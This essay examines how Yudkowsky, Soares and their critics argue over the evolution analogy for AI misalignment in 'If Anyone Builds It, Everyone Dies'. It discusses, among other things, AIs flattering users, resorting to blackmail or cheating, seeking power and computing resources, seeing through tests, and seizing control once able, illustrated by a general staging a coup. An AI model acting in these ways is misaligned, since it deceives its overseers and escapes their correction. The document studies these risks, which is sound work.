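# How Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies defend the evolution analogy in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

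## The analogy in the book and the objection from gradient descent

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international ban on the research that could lead to one.

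Their conclusion depends on several claims: developers do not understand the systems they make, those systems come to pursue goals, the goals differ from the ones the developers had in mind, and a superintelligence with such goals would win a conflict with humanity. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", argues that the goals will differ, largely through the evolution analogy: natural selection produced humans who do not aim to spread their genes, and AI training will likewise produce systems that do not aim at what their developers trained them for. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, when Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" something, they mean that it behaves as a chess program does when it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and they make no claim about feelings.

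### The argument of chapter 4

The book's main example is food. Put into steps, and following the retelling in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, whatever else those genes did.
2. Among early humans, people with a drive to find energy-rich food survived more often, so the genes behind that drive spread.
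3. Selection shaped the drive only indirectly. It left people with a liking for the taste of sugar, and with no built-in desire for calories as such.
4. In the ancestral environment the taste and the calories went together, so the difference between them had no consequences.
5. Humans later gained far more control over their surroundings and used it to satisfy the taste itself. They made ice cream, and then sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value.
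6. AI training also shapes a system through its outward behaviour. It will therefore leave behind drives that went along with good behaviour in training and that differ from what the developers intended.
7. A more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and will use them to satisfy those drives. The result could be as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

The first five steps describe the past. Step 6 applies that account to machines, and critics later aimed nearly all their objections at this step.

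Step 3 needs the most explanation, because a desire for nutrition itself would seem more useful to an animal. Yudkowsky and Soares explain its absence in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's free online supplement. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to pass on its genes, for example, would need a brain able to connect winter, eating and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before such a brain existed, and a blind urge to hide nuts was enough. Human taste has a similar origin. Genes that linked taste buds to an existing reward system were much more likely to arise than genes that encoded the concept of nutrition and attached the reward to that.

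For step 6, the same page gives an example from current AI. Developers often reinforced language models for flattering the user, and the models seem to have developed something like a basic impulse to flatter, which persists even when the user is sliding into psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well. This is probably the best support for step 6, because it does not depend on biology.

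The book states its conclusion in formulations that differ a good deal in strength. The economist Robin Hanson copied out many of them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review he published the day the book came out. In one, the link between what an AI is trained for and what it ends up caring about is "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". In another, the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", whatever the training. The food example supports the first formulation. As Transformer's *Book Review* points out, if natural selection had had a designer, that designer would not have wanted calorie-free sweeteners or seen them coming. But a surprising outcome need not be disastrous, and the second formulation needs premises that the food example does not contain.

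Sucralose is also an awkward example, as a reviewer with a background in social science and national security points out in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories brings them closer to what selection favoured. The reviewer is right, but grants that the preference would still have been hard to predict. Ice cream is a better example because, as the supplement remarks, eating only the tastiest foods now makes it harder to find a mate and have children. Contraception, another example Hanson lists, is clearer still, because it directly lets people satisfy the sex drive without spreading their genes.

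### How the two processes work

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates it with two genotypes of a plant that grows in dense patches where sunlight is scarce. One genotype grows faster after germination, shades its neighbours, stores more energy, and so makes more flowers, pollen and seeds, which makes it more common in the next generation. Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that its relatives carry. An animal that helps its sister raise her young can have high inclusive fitness without having young of its own.

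Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. A network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it does with an input. For each parameter, gradient descent computes which small change would reduce the error on the training data and makes that change. It repeats this a great many times.

A toy model with two parameters, w1 and w2, can show both processes. Let the error be (w1 − 3)² + (w2 + 1)², which is zero at (3, −1). Training starts at (0, 0), where the error is 9 + 1 = 10. The slope of the error is 2(w1 − 3) in the direction of w1 and 2(w2 + 1) in the direction of w2, so the gradient at the start is (−6, 2). This means that raising w1 or lowering w2 reduces the error. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its own slope. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the model to (0.6, −0.2), where the error is 2.4² + 0.8²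 = 6.4. The second step reduces the error to about 4.1, and after eleven steps it is below 0.1.

Selection has no slopes to work with. It begins with random variants of the starting point, say (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), whose errors are 8.5 and 13.25. The variant with the lower error survives, and the next round of random changes starts from there. This lowers the error, but by less than gradient descent did in one step. It also moves w2 from 0 to 0.5, away from its best value of −1. That change survived because the improvement in w1 outweighed the damage, and selection keeps or discards a variant as a whole, whereas gradient descent corrects each parameter separately.

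In both natural selection and gradient descent, the error alone steers the change. Neither process represents what the parameters are for or what a designer might have intended. Yudkowsky and Soares make this the core of the comparison in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, where they describe both as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is as required. They acknowledge on the same page that selection has to work through a small genome that builds a brain, while gradient descent acts directly on every parameter of the network. They consider this a large difference and count it against the developers.

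Unlike a real network, the toy model has a single lowest point, so both processes would end up at (3, −1) if they ran for long enough. A real network has an enormous number of settings that do about equally well on the training data but can behave differently off-distribution (in situations unlike those met in training). We therefore cannot tell from a low error which of these settings the process has found.

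### The objection

According to the gradient descent objection, the fact that humans do not aim at genetic fitness is evidence about AI only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever respect produced that mismatch. Critics argue that it does not, and that the differences favour the developers. Gradient descent shapes the trained system directly and in fine detail, and people direct the training, whereas nobody directed evolution. Kraus writes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check how things were going, introduce clever test cases and make changes. It also had no companies that needed to sell a useful product and obey the law.

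Of these two differences, human direction gives the critics the stronger objection. Fine detail makes gradient descent better at reducing whatever error the developers have specified, so if users reward flattery and the error reflects their ratings, training will find flattery sooner. With human direction, a developer who notices the flattery can change the measure and train again. But developers can fix only the faults they notice, and the book's argument depends on faults that stay hidden until the system has options it never had in training.

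Even if the objection is completely right, it only removes a reason to expect bad results, without giving any reason to expect good ones. Some of its earlier proponents were not optimists.

The objection is older than the book, which helps explain why both sides had answers partly prepared in 2025. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with a broad human range of abilities). Byrnes disputed the forecast that an automated search would design the whole workings of such a machine without its makers understanding them, as evolution had designed the brain. He expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, and preferred a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution: the genome corresponds to the program code, learning within a lifetime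 to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. He added that very difficult alignment problems remained on either picture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that safety methods would fail to survive, and Quintin Pope, also an AI researcher, argued that the human precedent for it came from peculiarities of evolution. A brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in twenty years, and before there was culture all of that learning vanished at death, while selection made one small change to the genome. On this view ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs in different surroundings, so their differing behaviour is no evidence of how one trained system acts when its surroundings change. Pope had already discussed the ice cream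 example in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise an AI's unwanted behaviour. Yudkowsky held even then that gradient descent was blunter than natural selection and would make alignment harder.

Pope's point about separate training runs is the most serious of these objections for chapter 4, because if he is right, ice cream is the wrong kind of example. But the point is not decisive. A modern child does learn to want ice cream in modern surroundings, but does so because sugar sets off a reward that selection fixed in surroundings where sweetness meant something else. A defender can place the mismatch in that inherited reward, but must then say what corresponds to it in an AI. The obvious candidate is the measure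 that developers train on, which they can inspect and rewrite.

### The dispute after publication

The argument resumed the day the book came out. Hanson published a review that day with a separate objection, that the book's reasoning would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, posted a short critical review on X that listed ways training differs from evolution. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, and MacAskill responded in the comments. Clara Collier reviewed the book unfavourably in *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk. *Contra Collier on IABIED* rebutted her review, and she responded. Another critic proposed in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* that training is closer to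 what animal breeders do. Kraus's review followed in December.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in the book how gradient descent differs from natural selection. The supplement's page for the chapter *You Don't Get What You Train For* lists this among the questions the printed chapter covers, and Bensinger points readers to pages 64 and 65.

Their allies defend the analogy to different degrees. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply to the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had put the odds of extinction from misaligned AI at a few per cent. Yet in *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agreed with MacAskill that the analogy is "of limited value". He also accepted what MacAskill calls the most basic disanalogy, that evolution was not meaningfully trying to produce creatures that would go on maximising their genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. MacAskill expects AI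 developers to try to do the equivalent. Harms traces much of their remaining disagreement to how incompetent one expects people to be.

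## The authors' reply that gradient descent makes the problem harder

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they think the differences make the developers' task harder. On two pages of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* and *Human Values Are Contingent*, they argue that human kindness came from peculiarities of evolution that AI training lacks. Both pages respond to a hope based on the evolution analogy, that AI training may produce something like kindness because natural selection was not aimed at kindness and still produced people who love their friends.

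### Why a small genome favours real friendship

Natural selection changes a brain only by changing the genome that builds it. Among our ancestors, individuals who looked friendly did better. A genome could produce that appearance by building an animal that really cares about its friends. It could also build one with detailed instructions for seeming to care when useful and cheating when safe, but those instructions would take up a lot of room. Yudkowsky and Soares call genes for real friendship "a simple hack" for producing the appearance. They explain honesty similarly. A complete guide to lying would not fit in the genome, and our ancestors had to look honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

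Gradient descent has far more room than natural selection for separate patterns of behavior, because it adjusts every parameter of the network. An AI that acts like a friend throughout training might therefore have learned a huge number of separate friendly patterns without any general concern for others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also favors simple solutions, but they think this tendency is much weaker than in natural selection.

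Suppose social life consisted of a million kinds of situation, each calling for either a friendly or an unfriendly act. A table listing the right act for each would take a million bits. A general disposition to treat friends well might take a few hundred bits and get nearly all of them right. A small genome has to use the disposition, but a large network has room for the table. An observer who saw only those million situations could hardly tell the two apart, but in a new situation the disposition would still favour the friend, while the table would have no entry.

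The premise about simplicity has some experimental support. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares directly trained networks with networks whose weights come from a much smaller network, which stands in for the genome. Both kinds performed equally well on the two test tasks, but the second kind found far more compressed solutions. One of the tasks was parity, telling whether a count is odd or even, so we can learn little about friendship from the result.

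A simple solution need not be a kind one, either. Lions also have to build their brains from a genome, yet they routinely kill other lions' cubs to make way for their own. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this to show how unusual humans are, but it also shows that the genome bottleneck alone does not produce kindness. Removing the bottleneck takes away one reason to expect a friendly AI, but does not give a reason to expect a hostile one.

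### How large the difference is

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how brains differ between individuals, gives the same total and compares it to the contents of an old compact disc.

The genome's capacity is tiny compared with the information needed to list a brain's connections. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the adult brain about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.6 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Only very small nervous systems can be specified this way. In *A critique of pure learning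 and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose genome can specify all of its roughly 7,000 connections. A mammal's genome has to supply rules for growing the wiring instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no comparable figure for an AI, but they use Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, as their example. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters occupy 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the genome.

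That ratio is too high, because a network learns less information than its parameters take up in storage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data was random, so a model could reproduce it only by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for a model hundreds of times larger, Llama can hold about 182 gigabytes, or 243 times the genome. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises other research that found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would lower the ratio to 135. Either ratio is still very large, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the network can hold more information than the genome.

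But the network has a bottleneck too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a language model as learning from trillions of examples, and at 3.6 bits per parameter Llama can store about 1.5 trillion bits. That is at most about one bit per example, far too little to store each separately. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they are full and then begin to generalise. The idea of endless separate patterns therefore fits badly with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It fits better with post-training, when developers teach the model to behave as an assistant using much less data. Since developers do most of their work on friendliness in post-training, the argument still has some force as a concern about friendliness.

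Yudkowsky and Soares also use the difference in capacity to explain why language models seemed "shallow" to them. Llama has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it must produce a token (a word or piece of a word). Their self-described "wild guess" was that the models of 2024 were enormous collections of fairly shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structure. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, another page of the supplement, adds examples that were current in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet going round in circles in a Pokémon game, and models failing to read clock faces that most ten-year-olds can read. Yudkowsky and Soares warned in August 2025 that the newest systems already looked less shallow.

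By late 2026 this description is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. A leading expert thought the proof worthy of Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Reasoning models can avoid the limit of 500 by writing out long chains of intermediate steps and reading them back, which Yudkowsky and Soares had named as one way the gap might close. Deep reasoning is compatible with a patchwork of motives, so their argument about friendliness survives, but they can no longer support it by pointing to the models' apparent shallowness.

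### The opposite conclusion from the same difference

Critics have used the same bottleneck to argue that AI training is easier to control than evolution. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that the genome doesn't record what an animal learns during its life, so selection can shape its motives only coarsely. Gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behaviour. They therefore expect a much closer and more predictable relationship between training and result, and compare training to human learning, as Byrnes had done in 2021. They write that if a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can confidently predict that the child will come to think so too.

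The example helps them less than it seems to, because children pick up their culture's morals partly by having a human brain, which selection shaped for life among other humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against the proposal to "raise the AI like a child". They argue that culture's effects depend on the details of how it interacts with our particular brains, and that a different species would have reacted differently to the same upbringing.

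Barnett and colleagues are right that finer control should make a model more closely fit whatever developers train it on. But many different arrangements inside a model can fit equally well, so finer control helps much less with behaviour in situations developers cannot reproduce than with behaviour they can test.

### Empathy and the robot arm

*Human Values Are Contingent* begins with people wincing when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early hominids needed to predict one another, above all to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each hominid had a brain similar to the others', so selection gave them a way to run their own brain with somebody else's preferences and knowledge. This simulation was never fully separate from the hominid's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little. They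 think sympathy comes partly from this incomplete separation, though they say the true story is probably more complicated.

They argue that an AI cannot take this shortcut because it does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and no pain signals, and has to learn about humans from scratch, as things unlike itself. It can learn to predict us very well without coming to share our feelings.

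They compare this to someone who has studied only biological arms and so might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and a supply of blood. Biological arms have these features because evolution could easily build them, but a metal arm with an electric motor works without either. Similarly, an AI could achieve by other means whatever friendship did for our ancestors. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that cooperation requires kindness. But it has an obvious weakness as a guide to language models because, unlike robot arms, they are trained to imitate huge amounts of human writing. That makes it less surprising to find some human features in them.

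Yudkowsky and Soares treat kindness as highly contingent. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they became social, and whose loyalties match the exact share of ancestry, 50 per cent for one relative and 12.5 per cent for another. Yudkowsky and Soares would be "saddened, not shocked" to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They also credit Christian universalism with a part in ending slavery, and doubt that abolition was inevitable. The point about slavery at least rests on history, but the imagined aliens only illustrate the authors' view and give a doubter no reason to share it.

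The claim about empathy is easier to test, and research on language models complicates it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate a vast range of characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Part of their evidence is that models represent the Assistant with the same internal features they use for people in the training text. For example, one feature is active when a person in the text is secretive, and artificially strengthening it makes the Assistant secretive too.

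If this is right, an AI assistant does use shared machinery for itself and others, but in a different order. A primate understands others by way of itself, while a model learns about others first and makes the Assistant out of what it has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be wrong to suggest that the shortcut has no counterpart in AI. But their explanation of the wince also depends on the hominid already having a strong drive to avoid its own pain when it imagined another's. A model can represent a user's pain in great detail and have no motive to relieve it, unless training has connected that representation to a motive.

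### Human text and the drunkard's conversation

Many people first respond to all this by pointing out that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether this makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, and that some of these may get tangled up in its drives. But they think caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target, and compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typos. The monkeys' chances would improve astronomically but remain hopeless. The comparison assumes what it is supposed to show, because it starts from random typing, whereas a language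 model can produce *Hamlet*.

*Deep Differences* gives a better answer. It argues that an AI does not have to become friendly to predict and imitate friendly people, just as you do not have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. It compares the language model to a creature shut in a box that must predict conversations between two aliens and has trillions of hours to learn how.

The drunkenness example does show that kind words from a model do not establish kind motives, since a good enough mimic would produce the same words. But it leaves open whether the model has such motives anyway. The example is also a convenient one. Alcohol acts on the body, and being drunk would make anyone worse at predicting conversation, so we should expect a good predictor to be sober. There is no comparable reason why caring about people would make a system worse at acting as if it cared.

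The authors define wanting by behaviour rather than feelings, which further weakens the comparison with drunkenness. Predicting drunken talk seems so different from being drunk largely because drunkenness is a physical state that the drinker feels. On their definition, an AI that reliably steered towards people's good, both in training and in situations unlike its training, would want people's good. The question is then how far an AI's friendly behaviour extends, and the comparison with drunkenness doesn't help answer it.

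Experiments can answer a small part of this question. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activity to find a direction corresponding to each emotion. They then asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Other directions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattery or cheating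 on tasks.

Concepts learned from human text therefore help steer what a model chooses, more than the supplement's image of a prisoner predicting aliens suggests, though how much more is disputed. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user, and that strengthening a feature changes the output because the model uses such features to predict text. On this view, evidence that the system has an emotion of its own would have to track the system's own history. The objection is fair for emotions, but it matters less for wants in the book's sense, which are defined by what the system does.

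Human text can also transmit the wrong human traits. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that the training taught the model to act like the kind of character who would secretly sabotage code. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as proof of "alien drives", such as blackmail, cheating and a chatbot praising Hitler, is distinctly human. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* also describes an informal search for alien traits in language models, such as emotions with no human counterpart, which found almost none.

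All this weakens the claim that AI would be alien more than the claim that it would be dangerous, since a very powerful system with the motives of a human blackmailer would still be dangerous. The human likeness also may not last. Marks and colleagues leave open whether something behind the Assistant has aims of its own. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the persona selection model worried about what will happen once developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, than for pretraining on human text.

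### Evolution as a likeness and as a contrast

Chapter 4 likens AI training to evolution, predicting that training will leave behind unintended wants as selection did. The supplement emphasizes a difference between them: selection produced kindness through a narrow genome and a primate brain, and AI training has neither. A reader may suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison inconsistently to suit their argument.

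The two uses are logically consistent. If the wants such a process produces depend heavily on its details, they will often miss the target, and a process with different details will miss it differently. But the authors apply the contrast selectively. Their explanation of the sweet tooth also relies on the genome bottleneck, since genes could reward a taste far more easily than they could encode the concept of nutrition. If a small genome explains both our crude appetites and our real friendships, then removing that limit removes a reason to expect either, but the supplement applies this only to the friendships.

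Their other explanation for crude drives is that animals such as the squirrels needed a behavior before they could understand its purpose. The order is largely reversed for language models, because pretraining gives a model some concept of helpfulness before post-training rewards helpfulness. Post-training could therefore in principle produce a drive aimed at that concept. Their remaining support is the example of flattery, which does not depend on the claim about genomes.

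The contrast also answers only those critics who expect AI to turn out kind because humans did. MacAskill and others rely instead on developers deliberately aiming for good behaviour, which natural selection never did. Against them, the supplement shows that developers cannot count on the accidents that made people kind, and must produce good behaviour on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries would find ways to do this, but they think we have neither the time nor the retries.

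They are also wary of biological comparisons in general, and recommend only specific and narrow analogies, used with care. They grant that in early 2023 it might have been tempting to place language models at the level of a small mammal, a lizard or an insect, but consider this a stretch even for that time, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. The comparison treats conversation as a specialised skill, like hive-building in bees, that hid the models' actual level. On the same page they liken the planning of 2024's models to a beaver's. By their own standard, the history of human appetites can illustrate how the behaviour that is rewarded differs from the wants that result, but it is a poor basis for predicting what any particular AI will want.

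## How much the analogy is meant to prove

Will MacAskill accepts that the evolution analogy gives a layperson the gist of AI training and shows why a trained system, in situations unlike its training, may behave in ways its developers did not train for. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get an AI to want what its developers intend. Much of the dispute since has been about whether Yudkowsky and Soares use it as such a guide.

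### MacAskill's list of differences

MacAskill's main point is the difference in aims: nothing in evolution looked ahead to contraception and prepared our ancestors for it, whereas developers will try to make an AI behave well off-distribution. He then lists further advantages that they have over evolution:

- They can watch the AI's behaviour in very varied environments, including ones chosen to make it misbehave.
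- They can shape an individual mind finely and deliberately throughout training, whereas selection had to choose among minds built from randomly varying genomes.
- They can use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to understand at least partly what they are making.
- They can train away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely.

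The point about power matters most for the book's conclusion, because a misaligned AI with no interest in power would be much less dangerous. But developers may reward power-seeking without meaning to. As Harms points out in the reply to Bentham's Bulldog, an AI that loses access to time or computing power during training usually does worse at its task. Training could therefore teach it to hold on to both.

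### Gillen's reconstruction

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that MacAskill had misdescribed the argument. In MacAskill's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from sucralose and birth control to a superintelligence whose goals are just as unpredictable and just as misaligned. Gillen reads chapter 4 as a longer argument about "complications", the book's word for unexpected effects in the link between what a mind was trained on and what it comes to want:

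1. The evolution analogy, together with a series of AI examples, shows that this link is complicated and that we understand it poorly.
2. Alignment is therefore not trivial, and fools should not attempt it.
3. Some complications are hard to spot.
4. Some complications are hard to patch.
5. Some appear only after an AI has done a lot of thinking and learning, after it has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or after it has built new AIs.
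6. It is therefore unrealistically difficult to remove every complication, and nobody should try with anything like present understanding.

On this reading, the analogy supports only the opening claim. Gillen thinks that spotting and patching complications would be moderately difficult overall, and that the strong conclusion also depends on complications that appear late. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, they would be warning only that everyone dies if a fool builds it.

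An invented example shows how much the result of testing depends on complications that appear late. Suppose training leaves 100 complications, each round of testing finds 90 per cent of those that remain, and 90 per cent of the repairs work. Each round then removes 81 per cent of the remaining complications, leaving 19 after one round, about 4 after two and fewer than 1 after three. But if 5 of the original 100 stay hidden until the AI reflects on its own aims, all 5 survive however many rounds the developers run before then.

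Gillen's version is a better argument than the one MacAskill attacked, but it still needs support for its premises that complications are hard to spot and hard to patch. Gillen acknowledges that chapter 4 gives only brief examples of the first and no evidence for the second. MacAskill's list challenges both premises, since varied tests and interpretability are ways of spotting complications, while fine shaping and training against power-seeking are ways of patching them. Gillen answers that current techniques do neither well, citing the strange behaviour of language models described throughout the book. This is a fair point about current techniques, but MacAskill can reply that techniques improve. Gillen's complaint that MacAskill ignores the late complications altogether is stronger.

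### One training run or the whole process

Gillen also argues that MacAskill is wrong to compare evolution with the entire process of building an AI. If the analogy is about how a single training run produces wants, then a difference between evolution and training is relevant only if it affects how predictable a single run is.

A commenter asked which of MacAskill's points could not apply to a single training run, and said it was unfair to hold only MacAskill to a distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares never draw so precisely. Gillen explained that a "single training run" meant gradient descent working through a training set, without people examining the results and making adjustments. The commenter thought very few readers would understand the book that way, and that if Yudkowsky and Soares did mean something so narrow, they needed to explain what happens when developers check intermediate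 results and adjust.

Gillen could not remember them explaining this either, but didn't think it mattered much for a general audience. In Gillen's view, readers who accept that strange goals are hard to understand from behaviour, and that patches often generalise badly, can work out for themselves what checking and adjusting would achieve.

The answer assumes the premises that MacAskill's list challenges, so the commenter has the stronger argument here. Part of the list also applies to a single run as Gillen defines it. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter whether or not anyone is watching, and developers decide what to reward before the run begins. The distinction excludes interpretability and most testing, but it doesn't refute MacAskill's objection.

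### Situations that no test can reproduce

Another commenter in the same thread, defending the evolution analogy against a comparison with animal breeding, argued that complications should be expected late because more power will widen an AI's options, as technology did for humans. An AI that was a polite assistant will become able to take over or run its own technology. The book illustrates the same widening of options with ice cream.

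The commenter argues that developers cannot test how an AI would behave once it could take over. Increasing the AI's power gradually would be like giving a rebellious general one battalion at a time. Developers could also try to trick the AI into thinking that it can take over, but the commenter thinks it wouldn't believe them, just as a person wouldn't believe a staged scenario in which they were God-emperor of the galaxy.

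Rob Bensinger uses a similar example in his reply to MacAskill. A ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day will still reach a day when a coup would succeed, and tests before that day don't reliably predict what the general will do after it. Bensinger then supposes that the ruler can read the general's mind and catches him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet. The ruler might train him to stop wondering, but that training has to keep working once a coup could succeed, and the ruler has only seen it work before that point. The problem is worse with AI, because the system itself will probably have changed by then.

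Harms adds that AIs become harder to fool as they become smarter. In Harms's view, training an AI to respond well when it knows it is being tested is not much better than training it to promise that it would never kill anyone.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to take over and one that can. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can see problems and correct them. Similarly, if we bred or engineered cleverer humans over many generations, we would have many chances to adjust before they could defeat everyone else. MacAskill likewise hopes that people will use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one.

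The middle range would provide useful evidence, because an AI that could steal money or copy itself without being caught would face temptation. An AI with a patient long-term plan might still behave well until the end. But Bensinger describes today's models as a mess of conflicting and local drives, and a system like that should give itself away sooner. He can reply that the mess will become more orderly as the AI reflects and improves itself, but then he is relying on late complications again.

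Being unable to test a system is also not enough reason to think that it will fail. No exercise can reproduce a general's opportunity to stage a coup, yet countries still give generals armies, and most never try. We know a good deal about how people behave in such positions but have no comparable record for AI, which is a good reason for caution. To conclude that the AI will probably turn on us, however, a defender needs some reason to expect its goals to diverge from ours when it has more options.

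The commenter takes that reason from human history. The analogy therefore has a larger role in the argument than in Gillen's reconstruction, because it also provides the main precedent for late complications. It is only one precedent, and MacAskill's main objection applies directly to it, because nobody was trying to prepare our ancestors for contraception.

### Making the argument without evolution

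Bensinger grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks they will not be enough if companies race to superintelligence. He denies that the book's argument is simply that evolution failed to align humans, so we will fail to align AI. He thinks evolution illustrates that the link between a training target and a much smarter mind's final goals is complex and contingent by default. He thinks researchers therefore face the kind of problem where shallow patches are easy to find and look convincing, but fail under pressure.

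He then restates the case without mentioning evolution. Optimising a system for success tends to produce a mind with many internal forces that balance one another to produce success in training. Today's models show signs of such forces, and developers' fixes seem to hide them without removing their causes. His example is a model that researchers have carefully trained to behave, but that starts behaving badly as soon as users switch to Portuguese.

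Yudkowsky makes a similar point without evolution in a comment that Bensinger quotes. He explains why the book makes little use of his old argument that human values are fragile, so an AI might care about love and happiness but not about music. He now thinks current technology is too crude to get even that close. He expects an AI to get some of what we value roughly right in training, but he expects the outcome it likes best outside training to be far from what developers hoped for.

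The supplement makes another argument of this type, which Harms quotes. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely end up with a mixture of preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn red in training but behave differently elsewhere.

Bentham's Bulldog answered the barn argument with five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. Harms thinks this misses the point, but responds to all five and concedes more than most defenders do:

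- *Developers train for good behaviour off-distribution.* Harms calls this an important difference with some hope in it, but doubts that companies will have enough foresight.
- *Evolution gave humans drives such as liking sex, and AIs have nothing similar.* Harms suggests several counterparts, among them politeness, ending responses with a question and getting people to press the like button. All of these can go with good behaviour in training and would be bad as final aims.
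- *Evolution cannot carry out a long-term plan.* Neither can reinforcement learning, but the people in charge of it can, and Harms agrees that this helps.
- *Evolution selected for fitness and not for caring about fitness.* Harms sees this as a similarity, because reward also depends on an AI's behaviour and not on its beliefs.
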